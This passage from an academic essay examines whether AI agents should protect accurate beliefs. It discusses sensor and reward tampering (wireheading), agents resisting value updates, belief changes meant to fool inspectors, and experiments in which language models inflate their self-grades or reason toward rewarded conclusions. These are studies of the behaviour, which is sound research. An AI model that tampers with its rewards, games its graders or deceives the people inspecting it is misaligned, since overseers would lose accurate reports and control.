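Good's proof requires that the agent not only conditionalize but also be certain that it will. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, because how you will react to evidence is an empirical question. For example, a stroke could change the way you reason. Many Bayesians also hold that an agent should give some probability to every consistent possibility, and failing to conditionalize is one. In his dissertation, *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023), Neth gives the example of grading papers without looking at the students' names. He prefers not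 to know whose paper he is grading because he might give too much weight to the student's A last time.

Suppose the pump agent thinks it might ignore a bad test result and wait anyway. We can calculate how strong this doubt must be for the agent to refuse a free test.

| | Perfect test | Gauge that is right four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without the test | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss if the agent reacts correctly | 3 | 9.8 |
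| Average loss if it ignores every bad result | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of ignoring a bad result above which it should refuse | 26% | 1% |

The perfect test is worth having unless the agent trusts itself very little. But the gauge saves so little that even a 1% chance of the agent ignoring a bad reading cancels the benefit.

This threatens accurate beliefs less than it first appears to. An agent that refuses the test keeps its credence of 0.3, which is still correct for worn pumps in general. It has given up information but hasn't become biased. Unlike a grader, who can't easily remove the influence of a name, an agent that can rewrite itself could correct the faulty reaction and then take the test. But it would have to design the correction using reasoning it already distrusts.

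### Utility computed from a model of the world

The argument for keeping beliefs accurate depends on the agent having goals about the world, and several researchers have tried to specify such an agent. Hibbard proposed agents whose utility is a function of their model of the world, and gave examples of such agents choosing not to delude themselves. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, similarly replaces the reward in AIXI with a utility function.

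Everitt and Hutter put the difference in symbols. Let *B*(*s* | *a*) be the agent's credence that action *a* will lead to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) its credence that it will then observe reward *r*. The two kinds of agent maximise:

- Reward: Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *r*
- Utility: Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*)

The observed reward *r* doesn't appear in the second formula, so an agent that maximises that formula gains nothing by wiring its panel to show green. Everitt and Hutter compare such rewiring to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions imaginable but makes its user useless to the outside world. Of the two agents, only the first would enter the machine.

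However, basing utility on the state of the world isn't quite enough, because the agent's sensors are also part of the world. A pump agent's goal might be to keep the light on its panel green. This goal is about the state of the world, but the easiest way to achieve it is to tamper with the panel. Everitt and Hutter prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if the utility function ignores the part of the state that describes whether the agent has doctored its signals. If the function only roughly ignores this part, so that doctoring can change a state's utility by at most some small amount, then doctoring can change an action's expected utility by at most the same amount.

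One proposal for finding such functions is to score every small patch of the agent's representation of the world and add up the scores. Since a sensor takes up only a few patches, doctoring it would make little difference to the total. This assumes that the people in charge care roughly equally about all parts of the world, and that the agent's representation is laid out much like the world. Someone also has to write the scoring function in terms of that representation, which may be unreadable if the agent is a neural network.

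### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Hibbard's approach can solve what Demski calls the *easy problem* of wireheading. Suppose we already have a box that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number for how good it is. An agent that learns to predict the box's output and tries to make it high will eventually tamper with the box. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate each future it is considering, it no longer has this reason to tamper, because the current box also evaluates the futures in which someone has altered it. Demski compares the difference between these agents to the difference between mentioning a word and using it, since the first maximises whatever number comes out of the box and the second maximises what the box currently measures.

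In the *hard problem*, nobody can build the box. For example, we might want an agent to satisfy a person whose wishes it has to infer from their words and actions. The agent could then meet its own standards by manipulating the person into wanting something easier to provide.

An agent can face the hard problem even when its designers have written down its utility function, if the function is too difficult to compute. Demski imagines an AI that is supposed to do whatever an ideal society would decide after careful thought. The AI can't simulate that society, so it has to estimate what the society would decide. If the imagined society would build a copy of the AI, the copy could take over the deliberations and make the society's wishes easy to satisfy. Demski tentatively proposes that the AI ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function.

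The hard problem also arises for beliefs. An agent with a perfect model of the world would recognise any device that fed it false observations and would see no benefit in using it. Real models are imperfect, so a designer has to worry about forms of self-deception that the agent's model doesn't represent. One of Demski's readers noticed that protecting beliefs is similar to protecting values. A model of how things are and a model of what someone wants should both fit something outside the agent, and the agent's own planning could corrupt either. The reader hoped that we could use our greater experience of protecting factual beliefs to learn how to protect values.

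### Learning what to value without rigging the evidence

An agent that doesn't know its utility function could try to learn it. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a design that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. Dewey's agent spreads its credence over many possible utility functions and updates these credences on everything it has observed and done. It evaluates each possible future using the credences it would have if that future came about. For example, a drone delivering a sandwich could learn on the way whether its customer wanted the sandwich at home or at work.

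But an agent that evaluates each future this way may choose a future because of the credences it would have there. Everitt and Hutter give an example from chess. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 2/3 to the utility function that rewards winning and 1/3 to one that rewards losing. It can move to a neutral position, which is worth 0 on either function, or lose, which is worth −1 on the first and +1 on the second. It can also fix its reward sensor at +1. If it loses and fixes the sensor, the evidence will fit only the second function, so its credence in that function will rise to 1 and it will value losing at 1. By its present credences, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than the neutral position's 0. An agent that chooses to lose for this reason makes the error of using a belief to evaluate itself, in this case a belief about values.

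An agent designed to avoid this problem by always maximising its current best guess about its utility function would treat that guess as its goal and foresee that a later guess would lead it to act differently. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent would resist updates to most values, since preserving its values helps it achieve them. Everitt and Hutter add that in the extreme case, the agent would remove its own ability to learn. Such an agent could want to know everything about pumps but nothing more about what it should value. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent's utilities stay fixed.

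Everitt and Hutter therefore keep Dewey's way of evaluating futures but restrict which actions the agent may take. Their agent has two sets of beliefs, one about which reward it will observe in each state and one about which reward each state deserves. It may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to, the two sets give the same probability to every reward. If the chess agent loses with an unaltered sensor, both sets give a probability of 1/3 to a reward of +1. If it loses after rigging the sensor, it is certain to observe +1, but the probability that the state deserves +1 is still 1/3, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor.

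It follows that an allowed action can't change the agent's expected belief about its true utility function. If *C*(*u*) is its credence in utility function *u*, then for every state *s* that the action might lead to:

*C*(*u*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *B*(*r* | *s*) *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*)

Armstrong had proposed a similar principle. It is the averaging rule that the judge's credences obeyed, because she allowed for how the prosecutor had designed the investigation. The unconstrained chess agent treats a doctored reward as genuine, so its designers have to impose the rule. Everitt and Hutter explain the rule with the example of checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is any, but seeing it should. Doctoring the sensor is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

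Under this restriction, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of an action reduces to:

Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*)

The agent behaves as if it judged each state by its present credences about value, and the observed reward no longer affects its choice. So the chess agent compares 0 with −1/3 and doesn't lose on purpose. In a simulation with 20 states, an agent that maximised reward always chose a state in which its sensor reported the highest reward. The restricted agent chose among the permitted states, and under most settings only states with accurate sensors were permitted.

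The theorem has demanding assumptions. The designer must ensure that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the second set from a few states in which the designer knows the sensor is accurate, and two were enough in the simulation. At least one action must satisfy the rule, and the agent must never doctor its sensor by accident. The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem.

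Two further weaknesses matter for an agent that can change its own beliefs. One of the candidate utility functions might value the observed reward itself. No reward could be evidence against that function, just as no number on the pump agent's counter could show that the counter didn't matter. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will start with too little weight to cause trouble. The proof also takes the agent's beliefs about the world as given. If the agent could edit those beliefs, it could convince itself that a rigged sensor was accurate, and the rule would then permit the action it was meant to forbid.

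### One agent or two?

Suppose a designer has solved these problems and built an agent that cares about pumps and has a protected epistemic layer. *The Credit Assignment Problem* doubts that the agent would keep the layer. An agent that tries to maximise utility in the world and accuracy in its beliefs is "two different consequentialist agents". If they ever disagree, the one that controls the agent's actions has a reason to get rid of the other. Demski thinks this would be strange if learning to act does require a protected layer, because the agent would be removing what had allowed it to become an agent.

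A reader offered himself as a counterexample, since he wants his own beliefs to be accurate. He thinks of his belief system as a tool, like his pocket calculator, that helps him achieve his goals and doesn't need to share them. A calculator that gave pleasing but wrong totals would be useless for doing accounts. Demski basically agreed.

The reply is convincing about motives. A calculator doesn't plan, so it doesn't compete with its owner, and the epistemic layer Demski had in mind didn't plan either. But people keep a calculator only because it is useful. Someone who only ever needed to know whether a bill was over 100 could replace it with something much cruder. Similarly, a pump agent that will only ever decide whether to repair worn pumps could delete its credences, keep the rule "repair worn pumps", and lose nothing by its own values. The calculator reply therefore depends on Levinstein's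 condition that the agent might use its beliefs for many different decisions.

The reply also gives the agent no lasting reason to keep insulation as a rule. An agent can want accurate beliefs without wanting a rule that stops it from changing them. It might follow the rule while it thought its own changes were likely to do damage, and drop it once it was confident in them. Demski accepts this about extremely capable agents. He thinks they might find specific false beliefs that are for the best, and that we should be comfortable with them adopting those beliefs, because by then they would understand the dangers and still think it was worthwhile.

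### The period before the agent understands

Demski and the reader worry more about an earlier stage, when an agent may be able to tamper with its epistemic layer but doesn't yet see why it shouldn't. Before that, it is too simple to tamper, as long as its designers don't make it easy. Later, they hope, it will understand that the world is independent of its beliefs and will want accurate beliefs in order to act on that world.

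The effects of this middle period could last, because an agent that later becomes wiser will judge its beliefs using whatever beliefs it then has. Ordinary updating can repair some of the damage. Suppose the pump agent is considering two hypotheses, that worn pumps fail 30% of the time and that they fail 1% of the time, and tampering has lowered its credence in the first to 0.001. If it then watches ten worn pumps and three fail, updating will raise this credence to about 0.7. But if the tampering lowered the credence to exactly 0, no number of failures will raise it. Failures also won't correct the credence if the agent has altered itself to stop learning from them. A designer should therefore protect the agent's way of learning more carefully than any particular belief, and should prevent credences from reaching 0 or 1 on matters that evidence could settle.

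Another reader thought that the order of training could get an agent safely through this period. If an agent came to care about something in the world before it learned how its rewards worked, it might have little interest in tampering with them by the time it could. Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. As he understands neural networks, the order in which they receive evidence often makes little difference. He acknowledged that this might be less true of reinforcement learning than of language models.

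### When an agent would leave itself alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) formalizes the question of whether an agent's design would preserve itself. It treats an agent as a series of decision-makers at different moments. An earlier decision-maker *trusts* a later one if it would prefer not to modify the later one when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties would prefer not to modify their later selves, at least not in ways that would remove the properties.

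Earlier research on tiling mostly studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far these agents can prove their own proofs reliable. This obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, so Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

Ordinary expected utility maximisers can want to change themselves even when their beliefs are perfectly accurate. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. After seeing heads, you would lose $10 by paying. An agent that updates on the coin and then does what looks best will refuse, so before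 the toss it would want to modify itself to pay on heads.

This gives the agent a possible motive to corrupt its beliefs, since its later self would pay if it falsely believed that paying would earn $100. *Updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai, removes the motive. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in, so it pays the $10 even though it knows the coin landed heads.

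*Understanding Trust* proves that updateless agents tile, assuming that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. This assumption is called *Policy Fairness*, and a policy is a complete plan for how to respond to every observation. Every self-modifying action has a version that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. Policy Fairness therefore implies that a self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as an ordinary policy that pretends to make each modification and then acts as the modified agent would have acted.

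The first theorem is that if an agent chooses its whole policy at once, no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every ordinary one. This follows almost immediately, because each self-modifying policy has an ordinary equivalent that is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes every decision in advance never has to trust a later self. Powerful agents would have to work out some decisions as they arose.

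They then consider an updateless agent that chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory and has to choose again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that its other self presses red is above 2/3, pressing red looks better, even though green both times would be best. The second theorem simply assumes that the agent doesn't fall into such traps. The third replaces this with a more detailed set of assumptions:

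- Each self-modification fixes just one response and can't force further modifications.
- Making a modification is worth as much as pretending to make it, supposing that the agent would respond in the modified way anyway.
- The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, though not what they will be.
- The later choice that looks best by itself is also the one that fits best with the agent's present choice.
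- The agent expects its later best choice to achieve at least as much as if it already knew what that choice was.

This is closer to real trust, since the agent relies on its later self without knowing what that self will do. But Demski and colleagues point out that the last assumption is very strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also think some limits on self-modification will remain in more realistic theorems, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change and so can't learn from experience whether it was a good idea.

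*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up manuscript, claims to weaken the last assumption by letting the agent make errors about its later choices. It argues that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The manuscript hasn't gone through peer review, so its proofs need checking before anyone relies on them.

### What the tiling theorems leave out

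Demski and colleagues model self-modification as a change in an agent's actions, not its beliefs. They say a fair environment shouldn't punish an agent for the details of how it thinks. By the same reasoning, although they don't discuss this case, the fairness assumption also excludes worlds that reward a belief directly.

Policy Fairness fails when the owner pays 25 to any agent that is certain its pump will hold. By its earlier credence of 0.3, an agent expects −5 if it makes itself certain and then waits, but −30 if it only pretends to make itself certain and then waits. Its outward behaviour is the same in both cases but the utilities differ, so the theorems don't apply. This means they don't settle whether the agent would keep accurate beliefs in the cases where it has the most to gain by changing them.

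Even in a fair world, the theorems show only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself. If it is indifferent, it might still do so. For example, changing one of its credences from 0.3 to 0.9 would leave its utility the same if the change never affected its behaviour. The theorems also apply to an agent that begins with badly mistaken beliefs. That agent has no strict preference for modifying itself either, so tiling can preserve a bad design.

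### Where accuracy may give way

An agent that cares about the world and judges by its present beliefs can still have good reason to give up accurate beliefs.

The agent might care about how it feels while it waits, as economic models of anticipation assume that people do. Suppose nobody can repair the pump for a week, and a credence of 0.3 in failure would make the agent worry all week, which it counts as a loss of 30. Keeping the credence and repairing the pump is then worth −40. Becoming certain that the pump will hold, and so never repairing it, is worth −30. The agent does better, at −10, if it books the repair, makes sure that it can't cancel, and only then becomes certain that the pump is fine. An agent that can bind its future actions can have pleasant beliefs without making the bad decision that would normally follow from them. Its false belief could still harm it if it had to make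 an unexpected decision during the week.

If others can read an agent's beliefs, the agent may gain by making them less accurate. Suppose a buyer who can inspect the agent's memory will pay 100 for the pump if the agent's credence in failure is 0, but only 70 if it is 0.3. The agent can't get the extra 30 by saying that the pump is sound, because the buyer checks the credence itself. It would have to change its credence to 0. It could keep a record of its old credence and restore it after the sale, but the buyer might find the record. The more thoroughly others can inspect an agent, the harder it is for the agent to show them a belief it doesn't hold.

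Finally, the agent's goal might be to maximize a reward signal. Such an agent can tamper with its sensor without deceiving itself about anything. Once it has done so, it no longer needs to know whether its pumps work, so it has no reason to maintain the gauges or the parts of its model that deal with pumps, though it might keep very accurate beliefs about who could switch it off.

### What each position recommends to a designer

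A designer who favours insulation shouldn't expect the agent to maintain the barrier. The barrier matters most in the middle period, when the agent can tamper but doesn't yet see the harm, so it has to be in place before then and out of the agent's reach. The designer should protect the update procedure, the raw observations and the log of changes before worrying about individual credences. They should also avoid rewarding the agent for what it believes, since this creates the incentive the barrier is meant to resist. They have to accept that the barrier will sometimes leave the agent worse off, as when it would lose 5 by refusing the owner's bonus.

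A pragmatist would put more effort into the agent's goals. If the agent cares about pumps and might face many kinds of decision about them, accurate beliefs are worth having by its own standards, so it has a reason to repair its epistemic layer when something goes wrong. The designer could test for this by offering the agent free information and harmless-looking edits to its memory, and checking that it accepts the information and refuses the edits. An agent needs more protection if it has one narrow task, because it could discard most of its beliefs without any loss, or if it doesn't trust itself to use what it learns.

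On the view that beliefs are decisions, the designer should let the agent change a belief when the change has the best expected results, judged by the agent's beliefs before the change. The agent in the pump example would accept the bonus. This is dangerous mainly because the agent will use the new belief to make its next decision. The designer could require the agent to store its old credence, its evidence and its reason for the change somewhere that the new belief can't affect, and to restore the old credence when the reason no longer applies. When the owner stopped paying, the agent would go back to 0.3 and repair the pump. But the stored record would then serve as a protected epistemic layer, and the designer would have to stop the agent from editing it.

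## What people and language models do when beliefs are rewarded

People and language models, the programs behind chatbots, can't simply rewrite their beliefs as the pump agent can, but both can gain from what they believe or claim to believe. Someone who expects good news feels better while waiting, and a developer may reward a language model for sounding confident or reaching a particular conclusion.

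People can say what they are rewarded for saying without believing it. If the pump's owner paid people to say that the pump will hold, many would say so but still order a spare because they doubted it. We have good evidence that a reward has distorted people's beliefs only if they show the distortion when they gain nothing by pretending.

### Why a little optimism costs so little

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and suffer when they expect bad ones. Optimism makes these people happier now but worsens their decisions, because they act on the same beliefs that cheer them up. The paper defines a person's optimal beliefs as those that give the highest average well-being over time, counting both anticipation and actual outcomes.

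To see how this works, suppose someone can prepare for a pump failure to any degree *m* between 0 and 1. Preparing costs 50*m*², and a failure then causes a loss of 100(1 − *m*). A person with a credence of *q* in failure does best, by their own lights, to choose *m* = *q*. If the true probability of failure is 0.3, then:

- The loss they expect is 100*q* − 50*q*².
- The loss they actually suffer, on average, is 25.5 + 50(*q* − 0.3)².

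Lowering *q* from 0.30 to 0.29 reduces the expected loss by about 0.7 but adds only 0.005 to the actual loss. The comfort is *first-order*, growing roughly in proportion to the change in belief, while the harm is *second-order*, growing with the square of the change. The harm is tiny at first because the person was already preparing by the right amount, and a small departure from the best choice does little damage.

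Suppose the person counts each unit of expected loss as one fifth as bad as a unit of actual loss.

| Credence in failure | Cost of worrying | Average actual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 25.5 | 30.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 29.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The best credence is 0.125, less than half the true probability. If worry counted as much as actual losses, the best credence would be 0. But if the person could only repair the pump for 10 or wait, slight optimism would have no effect, since they would still pay for the repair and expect no other loss.

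Brunnermeier and Parker apply the idea to investors. In one of their examples, everyone has the same tastes and can bet on an asset that does well with probability 0.75. At the market price, 78% of investors have a credence of 0.82 that it will do well and buy it, while the other 22% have a credence of 0.38 and bet against it. Both beliefs give investors the same well-being, and nobody has the accurate credence of 0.75.

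This model treats beliefs as decisions, but it uses the true probabilities to calculate each belief's consequences. This avoids the circularity that makes an agent certain of whatever suits it. The people in the model don't do this calculation themselves. Brunnermeier and Parker think of the process as unconscious, and their investors don't know that their beliefs may be biased. If anticipation didn't matter, the optimal beliefs would be accurate, because changing a person's actions by distorting their beliefs only makes them worse off in this model.

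Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out too optimistic about a problem and then think harder if they have a lot to lose from a mistake. If so, paying people to be accurate should reduce their bias.

### Wishful thinking about electric shocks

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction. In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The participants' answers did not affect whether they were shocked.

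Someone who cared only about the prize for accuracy would judge both kinds of pattern equally well. Someone who wanted to feel safe would tend to see the harmless pattern, and so would misjudge the dangerous one more often. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between harmless and dangerous patterns, and repeated the test online with the threat of losing money.

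| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Loss of money | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Judge the general tilt of eight patterns | Loss of money | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Loss of money | 8.5 |

Across all four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to judge. In the first experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 points for the rest. Participants who showed more wishful thinking in half of the rounds also tended to show more in the other half, with a correlation of about 0.5.

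These results probably reflect distorted beliefs, because a participant who knowingly gave the wrong answer would have reduced their chance of a prize without avoiding the shock. In the first experiment, participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that made honest reporting their best strategy. Their confidence was biased about as much as their answers. On average they gave a credence of 48.6% to having seen the dangerous pattern, although it appeared half the time. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it violates the averaging rule that held for the judge's credences however the prosecutor designed the investigation. A biased choice of evidence therefore can't fully explain it.

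### Does paying for accuracy remove the bias?

In the first three experiments, higher pay for accuracy had no significant effect on wishful thinking. When the prize in the second experiment rose from £0.10 to £8, the bias went from 16.6 to 17.0 points. With more money at stake, participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they couldn't get a better look at the pattern because it had already disappeared.

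Participants in the fourth experiment had up to 40 seconds to study the dots and could count them. Raising the prize from £0.05 to £10 made them slightly more accurate but didn't significantly reduce the bias overall. The larger prize did reduce the bias among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias.

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong, as *Optimal Expectations* suggests. The size of the threat also had little effect on bias. Participants felt more anxious about losing £5 than about losing £0.10, but their bias rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Engelmann and colleagues propose instead that people can deceive themselves without any penalty up to a limit, which depends on how clear the evidence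 is, but no further. This is similar to Demski's suggestion that we can slant our beliefs but not choose them freely.

Wishful thinking may be mostly a response to threats. In a fifth experiment, with 600 participants, half started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one of the patterns appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever one appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The first group showed a bias of about 14 points towards good news, and the second showed a bias of about 5 points towards bad news. Some of the second group may have been hedging by answering that they had missed a gain, which gave them a chance of the accuracy prize if they were right. The difference between the groups might help to explain why earlier experiments, which mostly offered gains, had mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues cite one that found wishful thinking in only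 one of three tasks, another that found none, and a third that failed to replicate an earlier positive finding.

The experiments support the main worry behind insulation. People's feelings about an outcome affected what they believed about it, and clearer evidence corrected this better than a larger reward for accuracy, which didn't reliably help. But the results don't show that participants would have been better off without the bias. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that the bias cost participants in the second experiment up to about £0.87 in expected prize money, and some of them might accept that loss to feel less anxious.

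### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting also tested their tampering theorem on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence.

Africa and Ting trained the models for 500 rounds in each of three ways. In the first, an outside measure of the answer's quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

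When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward instead. The lower quality is unsurprising, because a model that sets its own reward earns nothing extra for a better summary. Mistral, however, inflated its grades and still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

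For summaries, the average grade was about 0.92 higher than the average measured quality when the grade set the reward, and about 0.55 higher when it didn't. The two conditions were otherwise the same, so the reward accounts for a difference of about 0.37. The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret because Africa and Ting measured quality with ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, and a model that graded it highly might have been using another standard. On film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, the models didn't noticeably inflate their grades unless the grades set the reward.

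This experiment shows that training distorted the model's statements. Training made high grades more common because they earned more reward, and would have done so even if the model could still tell a good summary from a bad one. To test whether training also distorted its beliefs, researchers could ask the trained model to choose the better of two summaries when the choice doesn't affect its reward.

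The result supports keeping evaluation separate from reward. Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE, which a reader of *The Credit Assignment Problem* had offered as an example of learning without separate layers. The models did learn, but when they could control the reward, they learned to control it. Africa and Ting warn that separation may not be enough for a more capable model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades didn't affect its reward.

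### Rewarding correct answers and rewarding honest confidence

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to guess. A model with a credence of 0.1 in its best answer has an expected score of 0.1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it says "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the credence was above 0.5. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

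This argument is about the answers models give. A good guesser doesn't need to deceive itself, because knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't reduce the expected score for giving it. Reward also doesn't explain every false statement. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate text will make errors before anyone rewards it, even if all the text is true. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

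An older experiment illustrates that a model can make claims it is able to recognise as false. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often defended a wrong answer with further false claims. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured what reward does to a model's stated confidence. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives a credence of 0.3 are right three times in ten. Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. The other also stated a confidence *q* in its answer and lost a Brier penalty:

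reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The calibration errors below are average gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
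| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA and raised it only on the other tests, though Damani and colleagues summarise their results by saying that it hurts calibration. The model trained only on correctness probably claimed to be almost certain of every answer. A model that always claimed certainty would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests. The reported calibration errors match these figures. Calibration probably improved on HotpotQA only because the model got more answers right. Training on mathematics problems produced a similar pattern.

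Adding the Brier penalty made the model's confidence much more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. It isn't obvious that this should work, since a model might give answers that are sure to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and avoid any penalty. But if an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model reports this honestly, its expected reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

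An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always has a higher expected reward. If the reward were for calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by making deliberate mistakes and reporting zero confidence in them, much as a predictor could sabotage a pump to make it easier to predict. The logarithmic score is proper, but using it in place of the Brier penalty can also favor deliberate mistakes. An honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct would have an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberate mistake would earn 0.

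### Had the model lost track of its own mistakes?

On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's stated confidence was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If we picked one of each at random, the right answer would have the higher stated confidence only half the time. But the model also gives a probability to each word as it writes, and the right answer would score higher on that measure 72% of the time. So the model still had some information about its likely mistakes that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

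This suggests that the statement was more distorted than whatever lay behind it, but the evidence is mixed. The word probabilities were also far too high, and a simple classifier using the model's final internal layer did little better than chance. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Even the model with the Brier penalty wasn't fully coherent. Its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but often to more than 1 on other tests. When the sum is more than 1, an agent that used its confidences as betting prices would lose money to a bookmaker.

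The results support the claim that beliefs should be corrected for accuracy, and a pragmatist can explain why the Brier penalty is a good way to do it, since it reflects average losses over many possible decisions. The results give less support to putting beliefs in a separate layer. In the successful version, one network learned from a single combined reward both to answer and to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues also trained a second network only to predict whether the first network's answers were correct. Its best version had calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, slightly worse than the single network's 0.03 and 0.21.

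### Reasoning towards a rewarded conclusion

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so rewarding the answer may also shape the reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B, each to favour a particular kind of answer. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to recommend the risky option or the safe one, or to prefer an immediate reward or a larger one later. Over ten rounds, they had the model write 16 answers to each question, then trained it towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest-scoring one.

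Howe and Carroll then gave each model a set of principles that called for the opposite of what it had been trained to do. The more training a model had received, the less it followed the principles, and the more its reasoning twisted them to support what it had learned. In one case, a model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism. Models trained to choose safety found reasons for safety when the principles called for risk, and models trained to take risks did the reverse. The principles were introduced only after training, so the models had never been rewarded for twisting them.

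Howe and Carroll measured this by having a larger model rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, gave the same score in 27 cases, and was within one point in 46. This is fairly good agreement, but the larger model could see the principles, so its ratings may partly reflect disobedience rather than motivated reasoning. In most of the tests, the prompt also asked the model being tested for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which could encourage it to defend that answer. When the researchers left this step out, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less steadily.

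The experiment shows distortions in written reasoning, which isn't necessarily the process that produced the answer. The test questions were also mostly about what someone should do rather than what was true, so a model could argue for a risky investment while having an accurate credence that it would fail.

Even so, the result gives some support to insulation. If a model later uses its distorted written reasoning as evidence, its beliefs could become distorted too. The reasoning can also mislead others. Howe and Carroll found that it sometimes persuaded a small model checking for violations but rarely persuaded a larger one.

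### How these learners differ from an ideal agent

An ideal agent would foresee the effects of adopting a belief and judge them by the beliefs it already had. The participants in the shock experiments had no such choice, and their bias seems to have been automatic. If they had been weighing comfort against money, as an ideal agent with the same fears would, a prize 200 times larger should have made some difference in the third experiment.

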